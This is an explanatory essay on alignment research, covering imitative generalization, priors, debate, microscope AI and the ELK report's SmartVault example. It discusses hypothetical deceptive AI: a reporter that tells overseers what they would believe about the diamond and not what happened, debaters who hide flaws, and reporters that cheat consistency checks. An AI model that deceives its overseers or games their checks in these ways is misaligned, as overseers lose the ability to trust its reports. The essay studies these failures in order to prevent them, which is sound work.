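Barnes hoped that a readable candidate could score highest. If someone could express the network's detectors for ears and coats in a form the labellers could follow, people would find that z more plausible than an instruction to trust a black box, and it might fit D just as well. With a log prior of −45 and a log likelihood of −60, it would score −105 and rank first. She called this "sort of doable" but very confusing, because nobody knew how to represent knowledge in a way that would let the search find such a z.

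She also acknowledged that the husky case is artificial. In practice, someone would give the labellers a guide to dog breeds, or let them look through D and make their own notes. The scheme is meant for subjects that have no guide and where the pattern is too complicated for people to work out from a few examples.

### A long text or an annotated network

The most obvious form for z is a very long document. Christiano imagined a library of facts and rules of thumb. A person couldn't read all of it before labelling a photograph, but with amplification or debate they might not need to. In a debate, two AI systems could argue about what to predict if everything in the library were true, each citing the few relevant passages, and a person could judge the argument without knowing the rest.

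Finding the right library is harder. Developers train networks by calculating how each small adjustment to the parameters would change the score, and there is no equivalent calculation for the words of a text. Christiano suggested having people propose and revise candidates, training a model to imitate their exploration, and then searching within that model's compact internal representation. To be competitive, the scheme has to make this search nearly as easy as ordinary training of a network on D. Christiano acknowledged that the search looked harder, but thought it quite plausible that searching the compact representation would be easier than searching over networks. He was relatively optimistic that researchers could solve such machine-learning problems unless they were impossible.

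Barnes thought the biggest problem was that text may convey some kinds of knowledge poorly. It's easier to teach someone to recognize a husky by showing them several than by describing one, and people who carefully apply a written description may do worse than people who rely on unconscious pattern recognition. Pictures and diagrams would help with dogs, since humans are well adapted to vision. She was much less sure how to help people follow instructions about protein folding. In the interview, she considered the idea of writing out all the knowledge contained in AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. She thought that the text would be hopelessly inefficient to search for and that readers wouldn't understand it at all.

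Christiano had a related worry that a person who reads z and then makes a forecast will not do as well as one who has spent years practising on D. A human overseer who reads z may learn the concept without gaining the skill that comes from using it.

As an alternative, Barnes describes a neural network with annotations, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The search adjusts the network's parameters and the annotations together to find a combination that people consider plausible and that helps them label D. It can start from a network that is already trained on D and contains many useful features.

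To show the advantage, she imagines a blind person who has to label the photographs. A purely written z would have to take them through each image pixel by pixel, with calculations for finding edges and combining them into shapes. It would be enormously long and exhausting to use. With an annotated network, they could run the image through it, learn that the detectors for pointed ears, a fluffy coat and a tail were active, and conclude that the photograph showed a husky. They would not need to understand the lower levels of the network.

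Like the blind labeller, a biologist trying to use a protein model can't do the computation unaided, but the blind labeller knows what an ear is. If the protein model's intermediate features correspond to nothing in biology, an annotation can name them without helping the biologist understand them. Annotated networks do calculations that people can't, and they work best when the results are in concepts people already have. Barnes says it isn't clear what annotations would let someone draw on all of a network's knowledge, or understand it well enough to judge its plausibility.

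The annotations also have to be true. If someone labelled a boat detector "pointed ears", people who believed the label would make mistakes on D, which would lower the likelihood. That check fails if the snow detector is labelled "husky", because snow and huskies always appear together in D. Barnes relies on the prior for this case. A person who saw a "snow" feature switch on the "husky" feature, with no contribution from ears or coat, would find this implausible and give it a lower prior.

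This works only if someone has labelled the snow feature as snow. If its annotation said "fluffy white coat", the wiring would still look sensible and the network would fit D just as well. People could discover the error only by examining how the network computes the feature from the image, or by testing it on pictures of snow without dogs. The search therefore depends on ordinary interpretability research of this kind.

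In 2020 Christiano imagined a z many times larger than the network, which another model would produce a piece at a time on request. About a year later he told a commenter that he had generally moved away from this idea, partly because of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater hides a flaw too well for anyone to find it. By then he expected that z would have to reflect the structure of the network that developers would otherwise have trained. The commenter had suggested planetary motion as a model case, where D is the recorded positions of the planets and z is the laws of physics, a short summary that anyone can learn to use. Christiano agreed that z might be no larger than the network, since the network's parameters are already a compressed version of D. But he said that making such a z usable by people seemed really hard, and might just be the original problem restated.

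### What it shares with debate and microscope AI

Debate already lets people judge answers they couldn't have found, so one commenter asked Barnes whether imitative generalization made it safer or only more capable. She replied that the two are usually interchangeable. Suppose two AI debaters disagree about whether to approach a physics problem through forces or through the conservation of energy. Their only evidence is their experience of which approach worked on thousands of earlier problems, and going back over those problems during the debate would take far too long. The judge could reject all such claims and lose what the models have learnt, or accept them without being able to check them. Imitative generalization goes through the data once and records the lesson in z, where a debater can cite it.

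The resemblance to microscope AI is closer. Barnes presents both as ways to get a network's knowledge in a form that people can understand. Imitative generalization searches for such a form from the start instead of extracting one from a finished network. An annotated network is also much like the output of an interpretability project, and in the interview Barnes pictured annotations resembling the circuits that Olah's team had drawn for vision models. As an early example of a network's knowledge in understandable form, she mentioned OpenAI Microscope, the team's public collection of images showing what the neurons in several vision models respond to. She couldn't say whether it conveyed everything those models knew, but playing with it had taught the team a lot about telling dog breeds apart.

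Imitative generalization has a built-in test of whether people have learnt anything, which microscope AI lacks. An interpretation counts as good if people who rely on it get the right answers on D. Without this test, developers would have to judge explanations by how satisfying they seem. However, imitative generalization ends by using a model trained to imitate human labels on D*, whereas in microscope AI people never use the model directly.

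Both proposals assume that the network's knowledge can be put in a form people can understand. Barnes calls this a key challenge for both, and she would allow people any help available, including amplification and debate. The objective does not guarantee that such a form exists. If no readable z fits D as well as the network does, the search will return the black box or something worse. The assumption could also fail through ontology mismatch, if the network's concepts do not combine into human ones in any manageable way.

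*Notes on Learning the Prior* questions whether imitative generalization and microscope AI are distinct proposals. If Christiano is right that z must mirror the structure of the ordinary network, then searching for z looks like interpreting that network, and imitative generalization becomes a version of microscope AI.

### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had given feedback on Barnes's post, questioned whether people's priors are good enough for the scheme. As he read it, only the prior keeps z from including many particular claims about the world, and people are very bad at assigning priors even to simple statements. He called this the main reason we need science. Barnes accepted that people are not especially good at it, but said the best judgement of a person with AI help is the best prior available. If that person decided that a neural network's prior was better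 than their own, they could adopt it. She thought science mostly improves the likelihood by gathering more data. Scientists still need a prior to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit any set of results, and they prefer simple and elegant ones.

Her point that people could adopt the network's prior is less comforting than she makes it sound. People might well be right that a protein model's prior about proteins is better than theirs, but if they defer to it, they are again trusting a black box, which the scheme is meant to avoid.

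Ngo also had no idea, even in theory, how anyone could assign a prior to a conjunction of many large claims. Splitting the conjunction into parts doesn't help if the parts interact in complicated ways. Barnes answered that people would only have to say whether a given change made z more or less plausible, not calculate the prior, and that AI could help them. She wasn't sure how serious the remaining problem was.

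His third question was whether the scheme differs from the much simpler one of training an oracle to predict the future and explain its reasoning, and penalizing explanations that sound suspicious. Barnes said it does, because nothing in the simpler scheme ties the explanation to the reasoning behind the prediction. An oracle could predict in one way and explain in another, and its explanations would then be no help in working out how it would behave on new cases. In imitative generalization, the predictions have to come from people using z.

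Another commenter illustrated this with battles. In the past, 50 soldiers beat 5, and 150 beat 15. Someone now wants to know what will happen when 50 meet 10. People could have predicted both past results with any of three rules: "the larger side wins", "an even number beats an odd number", or "a side wins if it is exactly ten times as large". They find the last two absurd, so the search keeps the first, and they use it to predict a win for the 50. They make this prediction themselves instead of relying on an oracle to make it and then justify it.

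This answer is good when people can follow z from beginning to end. The distinction is less sharp with an annotated network, because much of the prediction happens in parts that people don't inspect, and the annotations on those parts can be plausible but wrong, just as oracle explanations can.

### The probability of a million statements

*Learning the smooth prior* (2022) discusses the problem of conjunctions in more detail. Geoffrey Irving, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote most of it in January 2021, and Hubinger published it with a discussion between Irving and Shah. Irving assumed that z would be too large to write down and that a network would generate statements from it on request. He could imagine people assigning a probability to a single statement, but the objective requires the probability that all the statements are true together, and he didn't see how to get the second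 from the first.

Suppose four statements describe a husky, in different words, as a big, fluffy dog resembling a wolf, and a fifth is that tomatoes are usually red. Each has a probability of 0.9. The four husky statements are either all true or all false, so the probability that all four are true is still about 0.9. Adding the tomato statement lowers it to about 0.8. Treating all five as independent would give 0.59.

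The error grows quickly with the number of statements. A thousand independent statements, each 99.9 per cent certain, have only a 37 per cent chance of all being true, while a thousand paraphrases of one such statement have a 99.9 per cent chance. A realistic z would contain far more than a thousand statements, and they would be partly dependent on one another.

Sorting the statements into independent groups would solve the problem, but Irving thought this would not work with a neural network. Networks represent statements as points in a continuous space, so it should be possible to move from a statement about huskies to one about tomatoes in small steps, with no natural boundary along the way. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which a language model produced mostly grammatical sentences along such paths. It also sometimes produced "i can't do it"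 right next to "i can do it". A z that asserted both would have a probability of zero, so each statement would need its own probability, which would make the calculation even harder.

Irving tentatively hoped that one could compute the probability of the whole of z from the probabilities of small groups of n statements, which he called the n-way assumption. People seem to do something similar when they form an opinion of a book from a few arguments they can hold in their heads. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that the assumption can't be literally true. The events "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4" each have a probability of one half. Any two of them occur together only when the die shows 1, as do all three, so both probabilities are one quarter. Replacing "1 or 4" with "2 or 3" leaves the single and pairwise probabilities unchanged, but the three events can then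 never all occur. Someone who knew only the pairwise probabilities could not tell these cases apart, and a dishonest debater could exploit that.

Shah thought ordinary debate might be enough. One debater says that z has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the other says 10⁻²⁴, and they split z in half to find where they differ. They keep splitting until they disagree about a single sentence, which a person can judge. Irving replied that the person would have to judge that sentence in light of the rest of z. The method works if only one or two other statements matter, which is the n-way assumption again. Shah also worried that more intelligent systems would eventually find the places where the assumption fails. Irving thought this needn't happen if people understood the failures well enough to leave a safety margin. Computer arithmetic, for example, involves rounding errors, but if a calculation's error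 has a proven bound, no system, however intelligent, can find an input that exceeds it.

Barnes's reply to Ngo partly answers this objection. A search can proceed by comparing candidates, and if two of them differ only in their statements about huskies, the millions of statements they share cancel out. But the comparison that matters most for safety is between a black box and a readable account of it, which have almost no statements in common. In the husky example, the result depends on whether the black box's log prior is −50 or −61, so people would have to get the total right to within a few points.

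Irving also thought a working method for judging z as a whole would have a benefit that debate alone might not, because it would have to look for contradictions across conversations. He borrowed an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued that a fiscal stimulus makes sense only if supply responds readily to demand, and a higher minimum wage only if it does not. An AI system could defend both policies in separate conversations without anyone noticing the conflict.

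*Notes on Learning the Prior* has a section titled "Is it time to give up?", which leaves the question open. Working directly on interpreting ordinary networks might be better, but the problems with the prior seemed more fundamental the longer the author thought about them. In a reply, Irving saw two ways to keep such a system safe. Either the simplifications people need in order to understand z leave out less than the available safety margin, or something like eliciting latent knowledge works and developers can restrict a model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret.

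### Attempts to build it

No published system seems to carry out the whole scheme. Barnes told AXRP in 2021 that she and her colleagues had nothing in mind "that actually seems like it would work", only a direction that seemed right. Researchers have since built systems for other purposes that resemble parts of the scheme.

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) comes closest to the form of the objective. A language model proposes hypotheses in ordinary English, and the system weighs them by their likelihood and by a prior estimated from human data. It can predict human judgements on small learning problems about numbers and sets. Ellis wanted to model how people learn, so the work is evidence that a computer can approximate a human prior over short hypotheses in simple domains. It doesn't involve teaching people anything they couldn't have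 worked out for themselves.

*Describing Differences Between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong et al., 2022) presents a system closer to the search for z. It receives two collections of text and describes in words how they differ. One model reads a few examples and proposes descriptions, and another ranks the proposals by how often they hold on a larger sample. On 54 real classification tasks, a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 produced a description similar to the human one 7 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning and ranking raised this to 61 per cent, and the best system, which used the 175-billion-parameter version, reached 76 per cent. The method also found shortcuts in text datasets, similar to the snow behind huskies in image datasets. But people had already described the differences in the benchmark, so a high score shows that the system can recover concepts people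 already have.

In an April 2022 comment on the post *Early 2022 paper round up*, Christiano said this work overlapped a lot with imitative generalization in motivation and approach, though as far as he knew his own writing had not inspired it. He pointed out that the system finds a description that tells the two collections apart, which may not cover most of the differences between them. He suggested that a company that trains classifiers for its customers could supply a written hypothesis with each one, along with the percentage of the classifier's performance that people would match by relying on the hypothesis alone. Customers could tell from a low percentage that the classifier was using something the hypothesis left out. For systems mostly below human level, Christiano thought the percentage might be very close to 100, and that it might already be worth replacing some opaque classifiers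 with a prediction of what people would decide after reading the hypothesis.

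## The ELK report: improving human understanding until it matches the model's

Suppose researchers solved all the practical problems of imitative generalization, debate and amplification, so that people could learn a great deal of what a model had learnt. Christiano and colleagues argue in their report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) that this might still not be enough to tell whether the diamond is in the SmartVault. They consider three increasingly ambitious ways to improve human understanding, and for each one they look for a case in which it fails.

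### Two pictures of the same vault

The SmartVault's predictor forecasts what the camera will show, and a reporter answers questions using the information inside the predictor. To compare possible reporters, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor contains a Bayes net. This is a diagram in which each node is a variable and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. A node can be as broad as whether the diamond is in the room or as narrow as the voltage on one wire. For each node, the net specifies the probability of every possible value, given the values of the nodes that point to it.

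To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and the planned actions. It then computes the probabilities of all the other nodes, a step called inference, and reads the rest of the video from them. Any tampering it predicts must be represented in some of those other nodes.

People also have a Bayes net, with different nodes. The direct translator computes the value of each human node from the predictor's nodes, so its answer about the diamond's location depends on what the predictor has inferred. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, then does inference in the human net to get the beliefs of a person who watched that video. Both score perfectly in training as long as people judge the training cases correctly.

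Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are messier than Bayes nets. But they see no reason why Bayes nets in particular would force a reporter to lie, and they expect messiness, if anything, to make honest reporting harder. So if a training method fails in the simple case, they have little confidence that it will work in the messy one.

The ELK report also works through a small example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules about their neighbours. The predictor tracks individual cells. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each block of a thousand by a thousand, and from these counts they have learned to recognize a few kinds of object. One kind, called D, has five cells and moves diagonally. When someone asks whether there is a D at a given place and time, the direct translator adds up the probability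 of every history of the grid in which the right five-cell pattern appears there. The human simulator works out the counts and reports what people would infer from them. If some other arrangement of cells produced the same counts as a D, people would mistakenly infer that a D was there, and the human simulator would report one, but the direct translator would not.

### How a proposal loses

Christiano and colleagues test ideas in a game between a builder and a breaker, which starts with the builder proposing a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a possible world in which the proposal might fail, including how the predictor works inside. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker looks for a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can still win by showing that the breaker's world contradicts itself or that training would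 favour the good reporter. Otherwise the builder needs a new proposal.

The breaker has to show only that the failure is plausible, not that it is likely. But the failure must be clear-cut: the model has to understand the question, give an answer that is unambiguously wrong, and know that it is wrong. Stealing the diamond and leaving a fake in its place would count. Replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years would be a poor example, because people could reasonably disagree about whether this was theft.

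Christiano and colleagues set this standard because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also think the worst case may be easier to study, because researchers can try many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment.

One reviewer of ARC's announcement, who had entered ARC's contest on the problem, found it strange that a single counterexample could rule out a proposal. The reviewer would have ranked proposals by how much they reduce the chance of misalignment, and wanted to know what ARC would do if it expected AGI within two years and still had no worst-case solution.

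An appendix partly answers this. If Christiano and colleagues were handed a powerful AI with very little preparation, they would train many reporters in different ways and distrust any plan that even one reporter flagged. They would also push debate and amplification as far as possible to improve human understanding. They think that doing this and adding deliberately tricky test cases may have a good chance of catching many bad reporters. Some of these strategies lose in their game, but a counterexample shows only that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, and doesn't show how often it would.

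### An operator who knows the trick

The least ambitious way to get better labels is to ask someone who knows more than the camera shows. A trusted person operates the SmartVault by hand, tries to fool colleagues who are watching, and then labels what happened. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the operator steals the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens. Everyone watching thinks the diamond is safe, but the operator labels it as stolen. A reporter that simulates the watchers gets this case wrong, so training corrects it.

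The operator can fool the watchers without being cleverer than they are. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people could find a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera if they looked. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. A watcher thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds that nobody has exploited them, and concludes that nothing is wrong.

The strategy fails because the watcher would understand the plan if the operator explained it, so everything the plan relies on is in the human Bayes net. A more diligent human simulator could therefore do the best inference possible in that net, in effect checking for all hundred vulnerabilities. It would miss only the tricks that the predictor itself had missed, and the direct translator would get those wrong too. The two reporters would give different answers only when the AI used something outside the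 human net, such as the obscure fact about transistors, and no human operator could deliberately set up such a training case.

Most of this argument follows from the set-up, since people can't use labels to reward knowledge that none of them has. It is less certain that training would produce such a simulator. No simulator could make perfect inferences, because an operator could, for example, encrypt a message that can't be decoded in a reasonable time. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume only that the simulator makes the best inferences it can, and they claim only that training might produce it.

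### Gradient descent may be more efficient than science

If the problem is that people don't know enough, AI assistants could help by greatly speeding up what Christiano and colleagues call "doing science", which covers all the normal ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading and arguing to running experiments. An operator with this better understanding could then set up and label tricks that no unaided person would have thought of.

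Christiano and colleagues set aside the worry that the assistants might themselves be deceptive. They assume that debate, amplification or something similar has produced assistants that do science well and describe the results as honestly as they can. This assumption makes their objection stronger, because the objection applies even if nothing goes wrong with the assistants.

The objection is that assistants good enough to teach people everything the SmartVault's AI knows might take far more computation to train than that AI did. Gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, repeatedly adjusts the parameters in whatever direction improves the predictions, whether or not anyone could explain the change, whereas science changes people's picture of the world only in ways they understand. Christiano and colleagues see no reason to expect these two processes to take the same effort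 to acquire the same knowledge. Either might take less effort for a given kind of knowledge.

The ELK report illustrates this with AlphaFold. One could train a more powerful successor to predict protein structures, or train a model to explain why a particular protein folds as it does. According to the report, it is very plausible that the explaining model would cost significantly more. In that case, the best way to study biology might be to train large networks to predict it, and people might understand nothing about those networks except that their predictions were good.

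The extra cost matters because Christiano and colleagues want a competitive method. Assistants might be able to teach people everything if the budget were unlimited, but on a limited budget people reach only the best picture that science can produce for that amount. A human simulator that uses this picture would pass every test those people could set, but would not report tampering that relied on anything beyond the picture.

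The ELK report offers this as a possibility and does not measure how much effort explanation takes compared with prediction. A footnote says that it "superficially looks plausible" and describes two ways a builder could rebut it. The builder could argue convincingly that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. Or, if a breaker answers "no" whenever asked whether people could learn some feature of the world by a particular method, the builder could question the breaker and expose a contradiction. So the breaker wins unless the builder can show that people could acquire the knowledge. This rule is reasonable for someone seeking a guarantee, but it gives little indication of what is likely to happen.

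The AlphaFold illustration also supports only part of the SmartVault counterexample, which requires knowledge that both takes too many resources to teach and is useful for tampering. An AI could know a great deal about protein folding that nobody can explain without that knowledge helping it steal a diamond. The illustration also compares the resources needed to train two models separately. It doesn't consider how much less work an explanation might take if researchers already had the finished predictor to study, though Christiano and colleagues take up that possibility soon afterwards.

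*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* makes a similar claim about the whole field, that the fastest path to more powerful systems will probably continue to reveal little about how they work. This fits how developers build models today. But developers have put far more effort into making networks perform well than into explaining them, so today's poor understanding doesn't show how much work it would take to explain them.

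### When "diamond" disappears

The most ambitious strategy is imitative generalization, which here means searching for the best change to people's Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues hope that this search could find the best picture of the world achievable with a given amount of computation, even if science could not have reached it with the same amount. People would adopt the new picture, use it to operate the SmartVault, and label the results.

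Ideally, the search would add an understanding of transistors and leave people's ideas about diamonds and robbers alone. In the worst case, the net that predicts best has no nodes for diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict the footage extremely well and still not know how to say whether anyone had stolen anything. Or the net might keep the familiar names but change what they refer to, which Christiano and colleagues consider just as bad, or worse if nobody notices. This problem, called ontology mismatch, defeats the strategy even if the search works perfectly.

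The human prior should penalize a picture of the world that contains no diamonds. But as the husky example showed, better predictions can outweigh a fixed penalty once there is enough data.

How serious this is depends on what the mismatches are like. The easiest to imagine is a mismatch in physics, where people describe the world in terms of solid objects and the AI models it in terms of atoms. Christiano and colleagues find such examples useful but unlikely. An AI might instead use higher-level concepts than people do, and forecast the course of a society from principles about memes, without referring to what any individual believes or wants. Christiano and colleagues worry by far the most about messy mismatches, in which a model relies on structure that nobody would recognize as a concept. It might, for instance, mix rules about how to think with particular beliefs, or reason directly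 from a tangle of correlations that isn't organized into levels.

As evidence for messy mismatches, the ELK report notes that researchers who look inside large language models recognize some of the structure but not much of the rest. The report accepts that the rest may consist of human concepts that nobody has found yet, and says that too little is known to be confident either way. This is some reason to think ontology mismatch is possible, but the report stipulates the mismatch in the SmartVault example.

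Developers might also use gradient descent only for narrow subjects such as transistors, and keep the ordinary human understanding of everything else. Christiano and colleagues ignore this option, without arguing that it would fail, because they want a method that removes the temptation to build broad, incomprehensible models even if such models turn out to be extremely useful.

### "So are we just stuck now?"

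After the third defeat, Christiano and colleagues ask this question and answer "Not necessarily." People may never have been able to find the winning Bayes net by doing science, but they already have it and can examine how it makes its predictions.

They illustrate this with an analogy in which aliens give us the code that simulates our universe, along with a renderer that turns the simulation into a video of us walking around and talking. People could try matching parts of the running code to ordinary things, and the right match might be obvious once someone found it. Christiano and colleagues therefore guess that the work could take "a mere few years".

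This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from a finished model, but the people in the analogy have a fairly limited task. They already know what a chair is and are looking for chairs in the code, so they would spend the few years mainly on finding familiar concepts in an unfamiliar system. An overseer who wanted to understand the transistor attack would also have to learn a new concept.

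The analogy is also a favourable case, because the code of a simulated universe describes at a low level the same things that people describe at a higher level, much as atoms relate to solid objects in the physics example. A messy mismatch would not have these levels. In another footnote, Christiano and colleagues say that if a mismatch between levels did occur, it would be unusually well suited to science, because scientists could track how the new structures implement the old ones. They also expect that the right translation would be relatively easy to pick out.

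The renderer makes the aliens' gift easier to understand because people can use its video to check whether a piece of code corresponds to a chair. The SmartVault's predictor also produces video, but after tampering that video would show a diamond that was no longer there, so people could use it to match concepts in ordinary cases but not in the cases that worry them most.

Christiano and colleagues are dissatisfied for a different reason. They want to describe how people would recognize the right match for any Bayes net or other model that a breaker might propose. The procedure could be much too slow to use in practice, as long as it convinced them that a team with enough time, or a large enough debate, would get the right answer. Developers could then try to turn that standard of correctness into a score and train a reporter on it. So the few years are not an estimate of how much time each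 overseer would need.

The ELK report says that without such a standard, the original problem remains. A person with AI assistants has a neural net that predicts very well and wants to know what it implies about the diamond. If developers train a reporter in the obvious way, they may get another human simulator.

Christiano still gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance in 2021 that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. Another reviewer of ARC's announcement later wrote that, as far as they knew, ELK was still an open problem.

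### Telling a correct reading from an invented one

If interpretability researchers found one neuron that represented whether the diamond was in the room, they might not need a reporter, because they could look at the neuron instead. Christiano and colleagues point out that the neuron might instead represent whether a person would think the diamond was there, but researchers might be able to rule this out by studying how it connects to other neurons.

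The hard cases are those in which a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated combination of things inside the model. Worst of all are cases where identifying the concept takes more complexity than the original predictor. The Game of Life shows how this could happen. The rules of that world fit into three short sentences, but a dictionary entry for an object has to specify every cell in its pattern, so it grows in proportion to the object's size. People's rules for how objects behave grow more slowly. If the objects were large enough, the direct translator would be more complex than the human simulator, and a training method that preferred simple reporters would choose the wrong one. (A real predictor would also need to describe how its world starts out, which could be far from simple.)

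A complicated reading is also harder to trust. Someone who can choose any rule for picking letters out of a long novel can make it spell out any message. The message then comes from the rule and reveals nothing about the novel. Christiano and colleagues warn that a sufficiently complicated reporter could similarly "make up" the structure that interpretability researchers hope to find.

People could look for signs that a reporter is inventing answers by checking whether its answers fit together. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, a harmless-looking pattern of actions has a 49 per cent chance of leading to tampering and a 1 per cent chance of really stopping the robber, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People can see the pattern but don't know that it helps with tampering, and would give each explanation a 1 per cent chance. To account for how often the diamond looks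 safe, the human simulator splits the probability equally between the two explanations. It reports a 25 per cent chance of tampering and a 25 per cent chance that the diamond is safe, but almost no chance of both together. The direct translator reports 49 per cent and 1 per cent, and treats the two events as unrelated. People could notice that the simulator's answers are odd without understanding the attack.

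A bad reporter might predict the check and adjust its answers to pass it. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists and that it could sometimes be easier than honest translation. They describe this argument as "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some check would make honest translation easier than cheating.

If researchers could fully specify the right checks, they would have a plausible solution to ELK. They could use the checks either to train a reporter or to automate interpretability, which is why Christiano and colleagues regard the two approaches as extremely closely related. The approaches differ mainly in method. Interpretability researchers usually study current networks and try to extend what they learn to larger ones, while ARC wants a method that works however the network is organized.

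The post *elk shaving* called ELK an incredibly narrow piece of reasoning, and a commenter replied that ELK gives an upper bound on how powerful interpretability could be in theory. The reply has some merit, since better tools for looking inside a model won't help if people can't tell a correct reading from an invented one. But the bound matters only for models as difficult as the worst case. Researchers identified the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku without a general theory of correct readings, because they could change those features and see the answer change from Austin to Sacramento.

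Even so, current methods can pick out the wrong thing. Anthropic tested several ways of eliciting from a model which solutions to school mathematics problems are correct, after adding features unrelated to correctness, such as punctuation, tense and sycophancy. Performance fell when the added features were especially salient to the model. Combining several probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) helped only occasionally. This is some evidence against relying on a large collection of reporters, but it doesn't test ARC's version directly, because Anthropic added the probes' scores together, whereas ARC would act on a warning from any single reporter.

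### Three costs that are easy to confuse

The arguments about AlphaFold, the aliens' code and interpretability can seem to contradict one another. If gradient descent finds knowledge more efficiently than people can, readers may be surprised that people could catch up with it in a few years. They may be equally surprised that people could do so when the correct reading is more complex than the model.

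Separating three quantities resolves the first apparent conflict. Let G be the resources needed to train the model, S the resources needed to reach the same knowledge through AI-assisted science, and R the resources needed to work out what the finished model knows. The AlphaFold argument is that S may be much larger than G. The alien analogy suggests that R may be much smaller than S. Both can be true, but neither establishes how R compares with G, which largely determines whether reading the model is competitive.

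Suppose G is 100 and S is 10,000, in some common unit. If R is 300, reading the model takes less than a thirtieth of the resources needed to rediscover its knowledge, but it quadruples the project's total. If R is 5, it adds only 5 per cent. Christiano and colleagues give no argument for either figure. The comparison is harder still because they discuss AlphaFold in terms of computation and the aliens' code in terms of years. A few years of work by a small team might cost very little compared with training a large model, but still take too long if developers replace that model every few months.

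The claim about interpretability concerns a fourth quantity, the complexity of the correct reading, which need not match the time it takes to find that reading. A complete account of which states of the aliens' program count as a chair would be immense, but people could be confident they had found the chairs long before anyone wrote it out. In this sense, a reading can be more complex than the model and also quick to recognize.

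A match that suddenly seems obvious is good evidence only if wrong matches rarely seem obvious too. If an interpretation is complex enough to produce what people are looking for even when it isn't in the model, a wrong match might be just as convincing. People could then agree within a few years and still be mistaken.

So the three claims could all be true, but each is most plausible for a different kind of model. People are most likely to recognize a model's concepts quickly when those concepts combine neatly into human ones, and the risk that they invent readings is greater when the concepts don't. The AlphaFold argument applies only if the model's knowledge is hard to explain, and Christiano and colleagues themselves say that science might do better than gradient descent when the mismatch is a neat one in physics. How much effort people would need to learn from a real model depends on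 which of these cases it resembles, and only experiments on real models can determine that.

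## Safety without teaching people new concepts

Overseers might be able to supervise a model safely without learning its concepts. Christiano and colleagues argue in the appendices to their ELK report that there is a good chance narrow elicitation, which seeks true answers only to questions people already understand, is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. ARC's later work requires even less of people, because computers would find and use explanations that nobody could read.

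### What an honest answer can leave out

Narrow elicitation covers only cases where the right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what was going on, so the model doesn't have to settle questions of definition. Christiano and colleagues accept that important things may happen that people have no way to ask about.

Christiano and colleagues care most about why things look normal. Suppose cameras show people living ordinary, healthy lives. The expected explanation is that the AI met people's needs and that working cameras recorded the result. But the cameras might be pointing at moving pictures, or the people might be automata or actors trained to look happy. Such scenes look normal only because someone worked hard to make them look that way. An honest reporter has to reveal that the expected explanation is false, but it doesn't have to supply the true one. If someone kidnapped a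 man and sent home a lookalike, the researchers would accept the answer that the resemblance "just happened by chance", because that answer rules out that he is the same man as yesterday.

They use an example of tiny machines in a person's brain to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable explanations by the model. Alice asks Bob to pick a number from 1 to 10, and he says 7 because the machines altered the electrical field in one of his neurons. The model may call this choice random, because people have no better account of why someone picks 7 and would also call it random if the cause were an obscure fact about the neuron's chemistry. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says Paris. People would explain this answer by saying that Bob knows the capital and is inclined to answer honestly. If someone has replaced that part of his brain with a machine that produces the answer,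 the model would plainly be wrong to say that Bob learned it at school.

The overseers' own concepts may be mistaken. Suppose they think miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the model knows about viruses. The model doesn't have to teach them about germs. Suppose ten guests fall ill after a party, and the overseers' only explanation for people falling ill together is miasma. The model should say that miasma was present, because the pattern they call miasma has a real cause. If someone had poisoned the guests, the model should not blame miasma, although the overseers might. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundary is fuzzy here, and they wouldn't reject a training method for getting miasma wrong.

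These overseers would learn nothing about viruses, but they could still supervise an AI that proposed a vaccine. They would ask whether people who received it stayed well, a question they fully understand.

### Leaving hard questions to wiser people

Christiano and colleagues compare securing a good future to guarding the diamond in the SmartVault. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can postpone the hard questions about what they want. Checking that people are safe should rarely involve borderline cases, because if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

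However, a powerful AI's actions also affect the distant future, which today's overseers can't evaluate. Whether an alien form of life matters morally, for example, may depend on concepts that nobody has yet. Christiano and colleagues therefore sketch a chain of delegation. An overseer compares people who could take over the job of judging, most obviously the versions of the overseer who would exist a day from now under each action the AI could take. The overseer asks the model what has happened to each candidate and prefers, for example, one who has eaten to one who has missed a meal. The chosen person picks a successor in the same way, and the process repeats many times. The AI predicts these choices and takes the action it expects the last person in the chain to like best. Each person only has to judge a short step, and the later ones have had time to learn what they need to evaluate the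 long-term outcome.

The AI would have to keep people safe and gather resources and influence for them to use later as they saw fit. It would not have to predict in detail what those distant people will think.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even for an AI that is also carrying out complex plans to gain influence.
- People are content for AI to provide the basics, by present moral standards, while future people work out the rest.
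- The AI is as capable as any unaligned rival, reasons competently about people, and answers honestly about the futures it predicts.
- The people in the chain are basically reasonable.

Small errors could add up along the chain. Christiano and colleagues consider this risk unavoidable because people already rely on their future selves in the same way, and their daily choices shape who they become. The first two assumptions seem more doubtful because they require that people in a competitive world can wait without serious harm.

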